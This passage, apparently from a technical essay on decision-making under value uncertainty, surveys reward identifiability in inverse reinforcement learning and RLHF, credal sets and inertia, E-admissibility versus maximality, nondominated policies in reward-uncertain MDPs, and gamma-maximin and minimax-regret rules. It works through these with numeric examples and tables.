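| Prefers option 1 to option 2 | 4w ≥ 4 − 4w | 0.50 to 1 |
| Chooses option 3 from all six | option 3 is best | 0.40 to 0.667 |
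| All of these | all the conditions above | 0.50 to 0.667 |

How often the person chooses each option can reveal more. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their rewards. If the model is right, someone who chooses option 1 over option 2 exactly 60% of the time must have a weight of about 0.55, so the feasible set shrinks to a single mixture.

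The set seldom shrinks this far, because real reward functions are not limited to mixtures of two known views. If the person's values could be any six numbers, choosing option 3 shows only that no other option is worth more to them. A function that gives all six options the same value fits this choice and would fit any other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for behaviour over time, since a reward function constant across all states and actions makes every way of behaving optimal.

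Kim and colleagues study imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best. They prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set, and always shrinks it if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to their declared limit, on combinations of state and action that nobody has yet demonstrated. For example, if rewards are scaled to sum to 1, earlier demonstrators covered ten combinations, and the new one spends 30% of their time on others, then a declared limit below 0.03 guarantees that the set shrinks.

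Comparisons between options also leave some questions of value open. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train language models on people's preferences between responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that such comparisons identify only differences in reward, so adding the same amount to every reward fits the data equally well. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the data support meaningful comparisons only between items or features connected by similar comparisons in training. If people compare poems only with poems and proofs only with proofs, the data don't determine how many good proofs a good poem is worth. Finding a common scale for moral theories poses the same kind of problem.

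Asking a different kind of question can sometimes resolve uncertainty that more questions of the same kind would not. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model in which the reward for each response has a mean and a standard deviation. Preferences between pairs of responses cannot determine both, but the probabilities that a response's reward exceeds each of two fixed thresholds can. With thresholds at 0 and 1, for instance, probabilities of 84% and 50% imply a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. Whether evidence can settle value uncertainty therefore depends on the kinds of evidence the agent can obtain.

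Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless while circumstances stay the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses people who choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. All the reward functions that fit such behaviour rank all policies (rules for what to do in each state) in the same order. This helps explain why inverse reinforcement learning can work well in practice. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

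But Skalse and Abate prove that if the consequences of actions change even slightly, two functions in the feasible set can be as far apart as any two reward functions. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 in those states have the same expected value as rewards of 101 and −99, so behaviour does not distinguish them. If the probability of the first state rises to 0.6, the expected rewards become 1 and 21. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and proceed as if it were correct.

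### Preferences and irrationality

Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments would remove the ambiguity about changed circumstances. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identifies an ambiguity that more environments need not remove. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. The paper proves that any reward function is compatible with any observed behaviour, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

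Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations need not exclude such planners. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and showed that several absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. In another, the person's only goal is to do exactly what they do. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of any explanation also produces another explanation of about the same length. Someone who chooses option 3 could be a good planner who values it most or a perfectly bad planner who values it least. Both explanations predict the behaviour with certainty, so observing it leaves the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the prior.

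Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, less formally, that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than the absurd ones, because they must specify the size of each bias. An observer therefore needs what they call normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Asking people what they want doesn't remove this need, because answering is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that the answers reflect preferences.

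The result is less damaging than it sounds. A sensible prior gives a credence near 0 to the hypothesis that someone is a perfectly bad planner, so it matters little that behaviour will never revise that credence. The problem is harder when sensible people make different assumptions. Someone who keeps putting off saving for retirement may care little about their old age, or may care a great deal and lack self-control. A single prior has to set the ratio between the probabilities of these two explanations, and that ratio will never change if all the person's behaviour fits both equally well.

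Later research has mostly chosen some assumption and examined what follows from it. Skalse explains why in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*. No data show reward functions directly, so every method must assume some link between them and what people do. Skalse and Abate found that the exponential model of choice still ranks all policies correctly if the observer misjudges how noisy people's choices are, but any other error in the model can make the ranking wrong. If the observer assumes that people behave optimally, any error in that assumption can make the ranking wrong. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who is still learning to act well. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring that person's preferences and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This research makes inference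 more reliable for those who accept the assumptions, but it doesn't derive the assumptions from behaviour.

### The part of the prior that data never revise

Statisticians call a model set-identified if even unlimited data would narrow the quantity of interest only to a set of values. In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020) split the prior for such a model into two components. The revisable prior covers whatever determines the probability of the data. The unrevisable prior divides credence among values that predict the same data. In the example with A, B and C, the revisable prior gives 0.5 to C and 0.5 to "A or B", and the unrevisable prior splits the second half between A and B. The credence in A is the product of two factors:

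P(A | E) = P(A | A or B) × P(A or B | E)

A prior can be split into a part that evidence can revise and a part that it cannot. Giacomini and Kitagawa keep a single prior for the revisable part, but replace the unrevisable part with the set of all distributions over the parameter values that predict the same data. They update every resulting prior by Bayes' rule and report the lowest and highest probabilities. If the lowest probability of a claim is 60%, the claim is at least 60% likely whichever unrevisable prior one prefers.

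As data accumulate, the range of estimates from Giacomini and Kitagawa's many-prior method converges on the set of values that the data cannot tell apart, provided that this set is convex. An interval based on a single prior can lie strictly inside that set, in which case the extra precision comes only from the prior. When Giacomini and Kitagawa applied their method to monetary policy, they found that assumptions about the direction of certain effects did little to identify their size, so the standard Bayesian results depended largely on a prior that the data could not revise. They suggest reporting both the single-prior and many-prior analyses so that readers can separate the influence of the data from that of the prior, but they don't claim that statisticians ought to use many priors.

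Their method would let the credence in A run from 0 to 1 once the evidence had ruled out C, which is too wide a range for an agent with some view about how A compares with B. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, develop a compromise between using a single unrevisable prior and allowing any prior. A simple compromise of this sort is to keep the ratio of the credence in A to the credence in B between 1:4 and 4:1. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) extends the general approach to models of discrete responses, deriving the uncertainty about the set of possible values from the uncertainty about the response probabilities.

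### Inertia

A range of 0 to 1 does no harm if evidence cannot bear on A, but it prevents learning if evidence can. Inertia is the failure of a very wide credal set to narrow even under strong evidence. Suppose A and B are the only hypotheses, a member of the set has credence p in A, and the evidence is L times as likely under A as under B. The member's new credence is

Lp / (Lp + 1 − p)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a member at 0 stays at 0 and a member at 1 stays at 1. The formula is continuous in p, so the other members still cover every value in between. The range therefore remains 0 to 1 after any evidence that is possible under both hypotheses. If the evidence is 1,000 times as likely under A as under the other hypothesis, a member that started at 1/1,001 ends at 0.5, and members that started lower end below 0.5.

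By contrast, evidence nine times as likely under A moves a range of 0.1 to 0.9 to 0.50 to 0.99, and a second piece of the same strength raises the lower end to 0.90.

Reward sets have a related problem. When a set's members have no weights, evidence can remove a member only if it is impossible under that member, not merely improbable. The feasible set in the table shrank only because the observer treated each choice as an exact report of the person's values. If the observer had allowed that the person sometimes chooses the worse option by mistake, no finite number of choices would have strictly excluded any weight.

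Vallinder argues that narrowing the initial range is not always enough. He considers a coin about which the agent knows nothing. If the credal set contains every distribution over the coin's possible biases, then after 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the credence in heads on the next flip can still be anywhere from 0 to 1. James Joyce accepts this result because he thinks someone so ignorant has no view about what the flips would show. For those who disagree, he mentions a fix that restricts the initial credence in heads to a narrower range and requires each member of the set to take every interval of biases seriously.

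Vallinder proves that the fix fails, because after any sequence of flips the members' credences still cover the whole initial range. His proof uses members that start with a count of imaginary heads and tails, to which the real flips are added. With an initial range of 0.1 to 0.9, for example, one member might start with 8,850 heads and 1,150 tails. Its initial credence in heads is 0.885, and after 500 heads in 1,000 real flips it is still 0.85. Each member's credence would eventually approach the coin's true bias, but at any given time some have hardly moved.

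Vallinder suggests that learning becomes possible if the set includes only members whose ratio of imaginary heads to imaginary tails lies within fixed limits. But this ratio determines only a member's initial credence, so his theorem still applies to the restricted set. Limiting the total number of imaginary flips would make learning possible. If no member has more than ten imaginary flips, observing 500 heads in 1,000 real flips narrows a range of credences from 0.1–0.9 to 0.496–0.504.

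In the coin case, the members disagree about how much the evidence shows, whereas in the two-hypothesis case they all agreed that the evidence was nine times as likely under A. When an agent is unsure about values, the members may also disagree. If some members thought an adviser's endorsement nine times as likely under A and others thought it half as likely, the range of 0.1 to 0.9 could become 0.05 to 0.99. The later section on dilation examines how evidence can widen a range.

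Vallinder's broader argument concerns the use of credal sets on the grounds that credences should never be more exact than the evidence warrants. On this view, a rational agent's set contains every distribution compatible with the evidence. Before any evidence comes in, the set contains almost every distribution, so the credence in any claim that is neither necessary nor impossible runs from 0 to 1. Learning an objective chance or an expert's opinion could narrow the range, but only if the agent already has reason to believe that the chance has that value or that the person is an expert, and those credences also run from 0 to 1. Vallinder concludes that the agent stays maximally uncertain about every claim unless the evidence logically settles it.

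The conclusion follows only from this strict motivation, as Vallinder acknowledges. But it affects value hypotheses at least as much as other claims, because moral views have no objective chances that an agent could learn. An agent who adopts any narrower range, such as 0.28 to 0.70, goes beyond the evidence. Critics of the single prior who accept such a range can therefore object only that a single prior goes further beyond the evidence than necessary.

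### Remedies for inertia

One response is to exclude extreme priors. Peter Walley found it unsurprising that a vacuous starting point gives a vacuous result, and observed that sets close to vacuous can still produce reasonable conclusions. Susanna Rinard goes further and denies that a vacuous set is ever a legitimate state of belief. Both positions fit the contrast between a range of 0 to 1, which is vacuous, and a range of 0.1 to 0.9, which is not. But the coin example shows that one must also exclude members that respond too little to evidence, and neither position by itself determines which members those are.

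The other response changes the updating rule so that the agent drops members that gave the evidence a low probability. Suppose the evidence has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, and the agent discards every member that gave it a probability of 0.5 or less. Only members with a credence above 0.5 in A remain, so a range of 0 to 1 for A becomes 0.9 to 1 after one observation. With a threshold of 0.2, the lower end would be only 0.56. The conclusion depends heavily on a threshold that someone has to choose. Vallinder adds that such a rule can make the result depend on the order of the evidence and can leave the set empty. He considers it more promising to treat the choice of the initial set as partly subjective, or to give the members weights that change with the evidence. Weights would make learning possible but would bring back some of the exactness that sets were meant to avoid.

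Dropping the members of a credal set that predicted the evidence badly is useful for doubt about values because it can narrow an agent's credence in C without making the agent take sides between A and B. If A and B make the evidence equally likely, members that differ only in how they divide credence between A and B gave it the same probability, so the rule keeps or discards them together.

Evidence can also change the credence in C without any special rule. In the earlier example, C has a credence of 0.5 in every member of the set, and the members differ only in the ratio of A to B. Evidence that is four times as likely under either A or B as under C lowers the credence in C to 0.2 in every member, as it would for a single prior. A's share of the remaining credence still ranges from 0.2 to 0.8.

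Leaving the ratio of A to B completely open works only if the agent is right that evidence cannot separate them. If the agent is wrong, the ratio stays completely open whatever they observe (inertia), and they never learn which hypothesis is correct. Limits of 1:4 and 4:1 protect against this mistake. Even if each observation is only 1.1 times as likely under A as under B, 100 independent observations raise the lowest ratio from 1:4 to more than 3,400:1. But if A and B really do have equal likelihoods, evidence can never correct either limit, just as it cannot correct the one ratio in a single prior. An agent who had chosen 1:10 and 10:1 would keep those limits instead.

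## E-admissibility and maximality, which can leave several options open

An agent who cannot narrow down the ratio of A to B still has to choose an option. Different options may have the highest expected value under different members of the credal set, so the agent needs a rule that takes all the members into account. Each of the three rules below reduces to maximising expected value when the set has only one member, but can leave several options open when it has more.

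### Three ways to rule out an option

Let M be the credal set and E_p(X) the expected value of option X according to a member p of M.

| Rule | Option X survives if |
|---|---|
| E-admissibility | there is a p in M such that, for every option Y, E_p(X) ≥ E_p(Y) |
| Maximality | for every option Y, there is a p in M such that E_p(X) ≥ E_p(Y) |
| Interval dominance | for every option Y, the upper expectation of X is at least the lower expectation of Y |

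An option is E-admissible if it is best according to at least one member of the credal set. It is maximal unless some single alternative is better according to every member. Interval dominance removes an option only if its whole range of expected values lies below that of some alternative. Levi proposed E-admissibility in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974), with moral and political decisions in mind as well as games of chance. Walley and the economist Amartya Sen favoured maximality.

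Every E-admissible option is maximal. If X is best according to member p, no alternative has a higher expected value under p, so none is better under every member. Every maximal option also survives interval dominance. If X is maximal, for any alternative Y there is a member p with E_p(X) ≥ E_p(Y). The upper expectation of X is at least E_p(X) and the lower expectation of Y is at most E_p(Y), so X's range of expected values cannot lie entirely below Y's.

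In the running example, options 1, 2 and 3 are each best for some credence p in A between 0.28 and 0.70, so all three are E-admissible. Option 5 is worth 2.35 under both views. It is at least as good as option 2 only if p is 0.4125 or more, and at least as good as option 3 only if p is 0.35 or less. No credence meets both conditions, so option 5 is not E-admissible.

To test for maximality, we compare options in pairs. Option 6 is not maximal, because option 1 is better at every credence below 0.75. Option 4 has an expected value of 3 − 2.5p. The next table shows where each rival is better than option 4 or option 5.

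| Rival | Better than option 4 if p is | Better than option 5 if p is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.462 | above 0.588 |
| 2 | below 0.667 | below 0.413 |
| 3 | above 0.286 | above 0.350 |
| 4 | – | below 0.260 |
| 5 | above 0.260 | – |
| 6 | above 0.478 | above 0.602 |

Option 4 is not maximal, because option 5 is better than it throughout the range. Without option 5, option 4 would be maximal. Option 3 comes close to being better than option 4 throughout the range too, but at p = 0.28 option 3 is worth 2.28 and option 4 is worth 2.30. No option is better than option 5 throughout the range, so the maximal options are 1, 2, 3 and 5. Walley interprets a definite preference as a willingness to give something up for the preferred option. An agent with option 4 would give up almost 0.05 units of value to exchange it for option 5, since the exchange gains at least 0.05 for every p in the range.

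Interval dominance removes only option 4, whose upper expectation of 2.30 is below option 5's lower expectation of 2.35, the highest of the six. Option 6 survives even though option 1 is better under every member of the credal set, so interval dominance is too weak to be a final rule. However, it is faster to compute than maximality. Troffaes calculates that n options require 2n expectations for interval dominance and n² − n for maximality, which is 12 and 30 for the six options here. He suggests using interval dominance as a first filter.

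Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions*, tested this suggestion and found that the filter sped up only one of three algorithms for finding maximal options. Their own algorithm was the fastest and did not use the filter. It ranks the options by their expected value according to one member of the credal set. The top option is E-admissible and therefore maximal. An option can never be definitely better than one ranked above it, so the worst-case number of comparisons is halved, from 30 to 15 for six options.

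### The dispute over the safe compromise

Option 5 appeals to anyone who wants to avoid a serious mistake, because it is worth 2.35 whichever view is correct. E-admissibility forbids it, but maximality permits it. One reason to forbid it is that no agent who adopted a single prior in the range would choose it. Levi points out that strict Bayesians and defenders of indeterminate credences agree that an admissible option must be best according to some distribution, but maximality does not require this.

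Maximality permits some very poor compromises. In Levi's Iraq example, it permits phased withdrawal even if George and Tony both score that option 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, because George prefers it to immediate withdrawal and Tony prefers it to staying. Levi gives this as a case where weakening the standards of rationality goes too far. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish disagree with him about convexity but also insist on E-admissibility.

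In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues describe one option worth 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, another with these payoffs reversed, and a third worth 0.4 in both. The probability of the first state lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Whatever it is, one of the risky options has an expected value of at least 0.5, so the constant option is never best and is not E-admissible. It is still maximal, because neither risky option is better under every probability. Each has an expected value of only 0.25 at one end of this range. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the risky options would give an expected value of 0.5 in either state, which is better than 0.4.

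Troffaes uses a lottery in the same way against option 5. A lottery with an 80% chance of option 3 and a 20% chance of option 2 is worth 2.4 under either view, so it is better than option 5 whatever the agent's credence in A. No lottery over the options is definitely better than an E-admissible option. If X is best according to p, every option in the lottery has an expected value of at most E_p(X) according to p, so the lottery does too.

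A defender of option 5 can rarely argue convincingly that the lottery is unavailable, since most agents can toss a coin or use a random number generator. A better reply is that the lottery guarantees 2.4 only in expectation. It has a 20% chance of producing option 2, which is worth nothing if A is correct. If the numbers already reflect the agent's attitude to risk, as standard utilities do, this reply counts the risk twice. Moral theories may not supply such numbers, in which case a cautious agent could reasonably prefer option 5. The choice matters little in this example, because at p = 0.40 option 5 falls short of the best option by only 0.05.

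Allowing every lottery over the options makes the menu convex. Walley proved that E-admissibility and maximality then agree if the credal set is convex and closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. The range from 0.28 to 0.70 meets both conditions, so both rules exclude option 5 once lotteries are available. The rules also agree without lotteries when there are only two options.

Schervish and colleagues showed that the agreement extends to open credal sets, which exclude their boundary, if the lotteries are over finitely many options. They also found an exception for a set that includes only part of its boundary. In their example, three options tie at an expected value of 0.2 under a distribution that gives three states probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. One of the options is E-admissible only if the set includes this distribution, but it is maximal either way, even with lotteries.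 The exception has little practical importance because few agents could say whether a single boundary point belongs to their set.

The difference between the rules is much larger for a reward set that contains only A and B. The two views rank the six options in opposite orders, so all six are maximal. Only options 2 and 6 are V-admissible (best under at least one permissible evaluation). Adding every weighted mixture of A and B makes options 1 and 3 V-admissible too, but it doesn't affect maximality, because an alternative that is better under both A and B is also better under every mixture of them. An agent who uses maximality can therefore ignore the debate about convexity, but in this case the rule gives no guidance.

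### Rejecting an option without naming a better one

If the menu contains only options 1, 2 and 5, option 5 is best for credences from 0.4125 to 0.5875 and is therefore E-admissible. If option 3 is added, option 5 is no longer E-admissible, because option 3 is better at all those credences. Yet the agent does not definitely prefer option 3 to option 5, since option 5 is better when p is below 0.35. A defender of maximality would point out that the agent does not definitely prefer any single option to option 5.

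Levi accepts that permissibility depends on the whole menu. When phased withdrawal is second worst in his sense, it is forbidden in the three-way choice but permitted against either extreme alone. He acknowledges that E-admissibility violates β and γ, two conditions of consistent choice that economists and decision theorists often impose. Condition γ, which maximality satisfies, requires that an option permissible in each of two menus also be permissible in the combined menu. E-admissibility violates γ because option 5 is permissible against options 1 and 2, and against option 3, but not against all three.

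Condition β states that if two options are both permissible in a menu, enlarging the menu leaves both permissible or neither. Maximality also violates it. When options 2 and 4 are the only options, both are permissible because each is better at some credence in the range. Adding option 5 rules out option 4 but not option 2. Condition β is therefore no reason to prefer maximality.

*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock 2020) identifies exactly which principles separate the rules. A choice function takes any finite menu and returns the options that the agent does not reject. De Bock interprets rejecting an option as being convinced that some other option on the menu is better, without necessarily knowing which. Under each member of the credal set, some other option on the menu is better than option 5, but the better option differs between members. On De Bock's interpretation, the agent therefore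 has a reason to reject option 5 without definitely preferring any particular alternative.

De Bock starts from conditions that both rules satisfy, and calls a choice function Archimedean if it meets them. Adding the same payoffs to every option must not change which options the agent rejects. A sure gain must be better than nothing, and combining gambles that are each better than nothing must give a gamble that is also better than nothing. An option that is strictly better than another must remain better when all its payoffs are reduced by some small enough amount. Two more axioms distinguish the rules from each other.

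Under the mixing axiom, an agent who would reject an option from a menu that includes some alternatives and lotteries over them must also reject it when the lotteries are removed. Since the lottery over options 2 and 3 is definitely better than option 5, the agent must reject option 5 even when the only alternatives are options 2 and 3. De Bock proved that an Archimedean choice function satisfies mixing exactly when it is E-admissibility for some set of probability distributions.

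The binary axiom states that an option is permissible in a menu exactly when it is permissible against each alternative separately. An Archimedean choice function satisfies this axiom exactly when it is maximality for some set of distributions. The only Archimedean choice functions that satisfy both the binary axiom and mixing are those that maximise expected value with a single probability distribution, so an agent who keeps several distributions and accepts the Archimedean conditions must give up one of the two axioms.

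This result shows what an agent gives up by adopting each rule, but it doesn't settle which axiom to reject. Mixing is hard to reject when the agent could easily set up the lottery, because rejecting it would mean keeping an option that is definitely worse than something they could have. For most agents, this favours E-admissibility. The binary axiom is more attractive to an agent who cannot commit to the outcome of a lottery and must justify rejecting any option by pointing to a better one.

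### Choosing among the surviving options

Three options remain even under E-admissibility. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, take this to mean that the agent has too little information to choose among them, not that the agent has chosen all three. More definite beliefs can leave fewer options. If the range were 0.45 to 0.60, only option 3 would remain under either rule. An agent who cannot narrow the range needs some other way to choose.

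Levi adds further tests for the options that are E-admissible. P-admissibility favours options that keep other E-admissible options open for later. S-admissibility compares the security of the remaining options, for example by their worst outcomes. As Schervish and colleagues explain, the tests apply in strict order, and a later test never readmits an option that failed an earlier one. The worst values of options 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0 and 2, so security favours option 3. Option 5 has a higher worst value of 2.35 but has already failed the test of E-admissibility. Gamma-maximin, which the next section discusses, makes security the main test and chooses option 5.

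Comparing worst outcomes is less straightforward when the doubt is about values, because many moral theories have no natural zero point. For a reward set containing only A and B, options 6 and 2 are V-admissible. Their worst values are −0.3 and 0, so the security test selects option 2. Adding 1 to every value under B doesn't change the differences between options, so the same two options remain V-admissible. But the worst value of option 6 rises to 0.7 while that of option 2 stays at 0, so the security test now selects option 6. This test therefore needs a common zero for the two views, unlike Levi's first test.

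The agent could also pick arbitrarily. According to Levi, expected utility permits any E-admissible option, so an agent who simply takes option 1 has made no mistake. But using a coin to pick can be a mistake. A fair coin toss between options 1 and 2 is worth 2 under either view, while option 3 is worth at least 2.28 under every member. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) proved in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* that, in general, a lottery is E-admissible only if all its options tie for best under a single member. A lottery over options 2 and 3 meets this condition because they tie for best at p = 0.40. A lottery over options 1 and 2 fails it because they tie only at p = 0.50, where option 3 is better than both.

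Asking for more information is often better than picking an option, especially for an agent who acts on someone else's behalf. Decadt and colleagues developed a method for learning from what a person rejects. If the person would definitely reject option 2 in favour of option 3, then 2 + p must exceed 4 − 4p, so p is above 0.40. Only options 1 and 3 are then E-admissible.

The method also accepts less specific answers. Suppose the person would reject option 5 when given options 1, 2 and 5, but can't say which of the other two they would choose. Option 1 is better than option 5 if p is above 0.5875, and option 2 is better than option 5 if p is below 0.4125. The range from 0.28 to 0.70 therefore splits into two pieces, one up to 0.4125 and one from 0.5875, which together aren't convex. Levi, who requires convexity, would have to fill the gap, which would make option 5 permissible again and contradict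 the person's answer. Earlier methods for E-admissibility used only comparisons between pairs of options, so they could not represent such an answer. Decadt and colleagues' algorithm checks each possible combination of reasons for the rejections with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

### Degrees of E-admissibility

E-admissibility does not distinguish an option that is best under almost every member of the credal set from one that is best under only a single member. It also treats all inadmissible options alike, even if some are nearly admissible. Jansen and colleagues introduced measures of both differences.

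For maximal options that are not E-admissible, Jansen and colleagues measure how much the members of the credal set that defend the option disagree. They use the example of a politician who consults a committee of experts. E-admissibility requires one expert to consider the option best, while maximality allows a different expert to defend it against each alternative, however much those experts disagree. Jansen and colleagues' intermediate rule allows different defenders but limits the distance between them to a number ε. Setting ε to 0 gives E-admissibility, and a large enough ε gives maximality.

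Defending option 5 against option 2 requires a credence in A of at least 0.4125, and defending it against option 3 requires one of at most 0.35. The gap is 0.0625. Jansen and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences in probability over all the hypotheses. The credence in B differs by the same amount, so the distance here is 0.125. Option 5 is therefore permissible if ε is at least 0.125.

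The measure can also distinguish between options that are equally safe. In an example partly due to Seidenfeld, the probability of the first of two states lies between 0.3 and 0.8. One option is worth 0.4 in both states, and another is worth 0.6 in the first and about 0.31 in the second. Both have a lower expectation of 0.4, and neither is E-admissible, because two risky options are also available. The second option is permissible at an ε of 0.2, but the first is not, even at 0.3. Jansen and colleagues suggest that this could be a reason to prefer the second.

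For E-admissible options, Jansen and colleagues measure the size of the set of distributions that make the option best. The maximal extent is the largest distance between two such distributions. In the running example, it is 0.267 for option 3, which is best from 0.40 to 0.667, 0.12 for option 2, and 0.033 for option 1. With more than two hypotheses, a long, thin set could have a large maximal extent but very little volume. They therefore also define a uniform extent, which is half the width of the largest cube-like region that fits inside the set. With two hypotheses, the uniform extent is half the maximal extent.

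Option 3 does best on both measures, but this depends on the limits of the credal set. If the lower limit were 0.10 instead of 0.28, option 2 would be best over a range of 0.30 and would overtake option 3. An agent without a firm reason for the lower limit would have no firm reason to rely on this ranking. Choosing the option with the largest extent also treats equal stretches of credence as equally important, which comes close to giving the set's members the equal weights that critics of the single prior wanted to avoid. The measures are more useful for describing how robust a choice is than for making it.

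### Policies that are optimal for some reward

The same ideas apply when an agent makes many choices in sequence. A Markov decision process represents such a problem with states, the actions available in each state, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each action in each state. The value of a policy is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later times usually discounted. Value is therefore linear in the rewards, just as expected value in the running example is linear in the credence in A.

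In 2010, Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier studied decision processes with a convex set of possible reward functions instead of a single one. They focused on nondominated policies, which are optimal for at least one reward function in the set. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, require a nondominated policy to be strictly better than every other policy under some reward function. Without this requirement, a constant reward function in the set would make every policy nondominated.

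Nondominated policies correspond to V-admissible options, although the name suggests a test between pairs. Because the reward set here is convex and the agent can randomise between policies, the policies that are optimal for some reward function are, apart from ties, the same as those that no alternative beats under every reward function.

Regan and Boutilier's algorithm, πWitness, picks any reward function in the set and starts a list with an optimal policy for it. It then changes the policy's action in one state at a time and searches for a reward function under which the changed policy would be better than every policy on the list. If it finds one, it adds an optimal policy for that reward function to the list. The list is complete when it can find no more. Each search compares the changed policy with every policy on the list, so the searches become slower as the list grows.

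Oh and Kim's algorithm uses geometry to avoid these growing searches. Each nondominated policy is optimal in one region of the reward set, and together the regions cover the whole set. The algorithm finds an optimal policy for one reward function, calculates the boundaries of that policy's region, and finds an optimal policy on the other side of each boundary. It repeats this until it finds no new policies.

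For example, suppose the algorithm is applied to weighted mixtures of A and B, starting with a weight of 0.50 on A. It would find that option 3 is best there and at all weights between 0.40 and 0.667. Crossing the lower boundary would lead to option 2, and crossing the upper one would lead to option 1, which is best up to 0.75. Above 0.75, the algorithm would find option 6. It would never reach options 4 and 5, because neither is best at any weight.

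The work needed for each region doesn't depend on how many policies have already been found, so the algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of nondominated policies. In Oh and Kim's experiments on randomly generated problems, it was orders of magnitude faster than πWitness. But with five actions in each of 64 states, there are 5⁶⁴ deterministic policies, or about 5 × 10⁴⁴, and in principle all of them could be nondominated.

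Oh and Kim therefore also developed an approximate version, which follows random straight lines through the reward set and records the policies whose regions the lines cross. They measured how long it took to find enough policies to calculate the minimax regret with an error below 1%. Minimax regret is the smallest achievable value of the largest possible shortfall. The table gives averages for problems with five actions.

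| States | Dimensions of the reward set | Nondominated policies | Policies found by the approximate version | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 30.5 | 14.0 | 0.3 |
| 32 | 3 | 716.4 | 164.2 | 4.0 |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252.2 | 456.8 | 26.2 |
| 64 | 4 | 10,696.8 | 841.6 | 32.5 |

With 64 states, adding a fourth dimension to the reward set multiplied the number of nondominated policies by more than eight. Each dimension is another way the reward functions can differ, so even a modest increase in doubt about values can leave thousands more policies open. E-admissibility alone therefore gives an agent with many unsettled values very little guidance. The increase also affects the calculation of minimax regret, because finding the nondominated policies takes most of the time.

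A good choice doesn't require the full list of nondominated policies. On the largest problems, the approximate version took 26 seconds to bring the error in the minimax regret below 5%, while a version of πWitness that can stop early took 243 seconds. But πWitness needed only about 72 policies, fewer than 1% of the nondominated ones, because it prioritises the most useful policies. The approximate version needed about 730.

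## Worst-case and minimax-regret rules for sets of rewards

E-admissibility permits options 1, 2 and 3 of the running example, and maximality also permits option 5. An agent who needs a single option can instead score each one by its worst case over the set and choose the one with the best score. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) distinguishes rules such as gamma-maximin, which return a single option, from rules that can return several incomparable ones.

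### Worst value and worst shortfall

Gamma-maximin picks the option with the highest lower expectation. In the example this is option 5, at 2.35, just ahead of option 3, at 2.28. Troffaes compares the rule to a game against nature, in which nature picks the member of the credal set that makes the agent's expected gain smallest. If the set is vacuous, the rule becomes ordinary maximin, which compares options only by their worst payoffs. An optimist could instead pick the option with the highest upper expectation, which is option 2, at 2.88.

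Under E-admissibility and maximality, narrowing the credal set can rule out options but never add any. Troffaes points out that gamma-maximin lacks this property. It picks option 5 for the vacuous set and for the range from 0.28 to 0.70, but option 3 for the range from 0.45 to 0.60. Troffaes also notes that gamma-maximin usually selects one option even in complete ignorance, so a definite answer from it doesn't show that the agent has definite beliefs.

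Minimax regret compares each option with what the agent could have had. If p is a member of the set, the regret of option X under p is

R(X, p) = max over Y of E_p(Y) − E_p(X)

The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest regret over the set is smallest. With two value hypotheses, an option's largest regret always occurs at one end of the credence range. This is because each option's expected value is a straight-line function of the credence, and the highest of several straight lines minus another straight line is convex.

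| Option | Regret at credence 0.28 in A | Regret at 0.70 | Largest regret | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 1.95 | 0.02 | 1.95 | 0.93 |

Minimax regret also picks option 5, but the two rules can disagree. *Great Expectations. Part II* notes that maximin, minimax regret and expected utility give different recommendations in general. If the upper limit of the range rises from 0.70 to 0.80, gamma-maximin still picks option 5, but minimax regret switches to option 3. Option 6 is worth 3.22 at a credence of 0.80, which gives option 5 a regret of 0.87, while option 3's largest regret is still 0.60.

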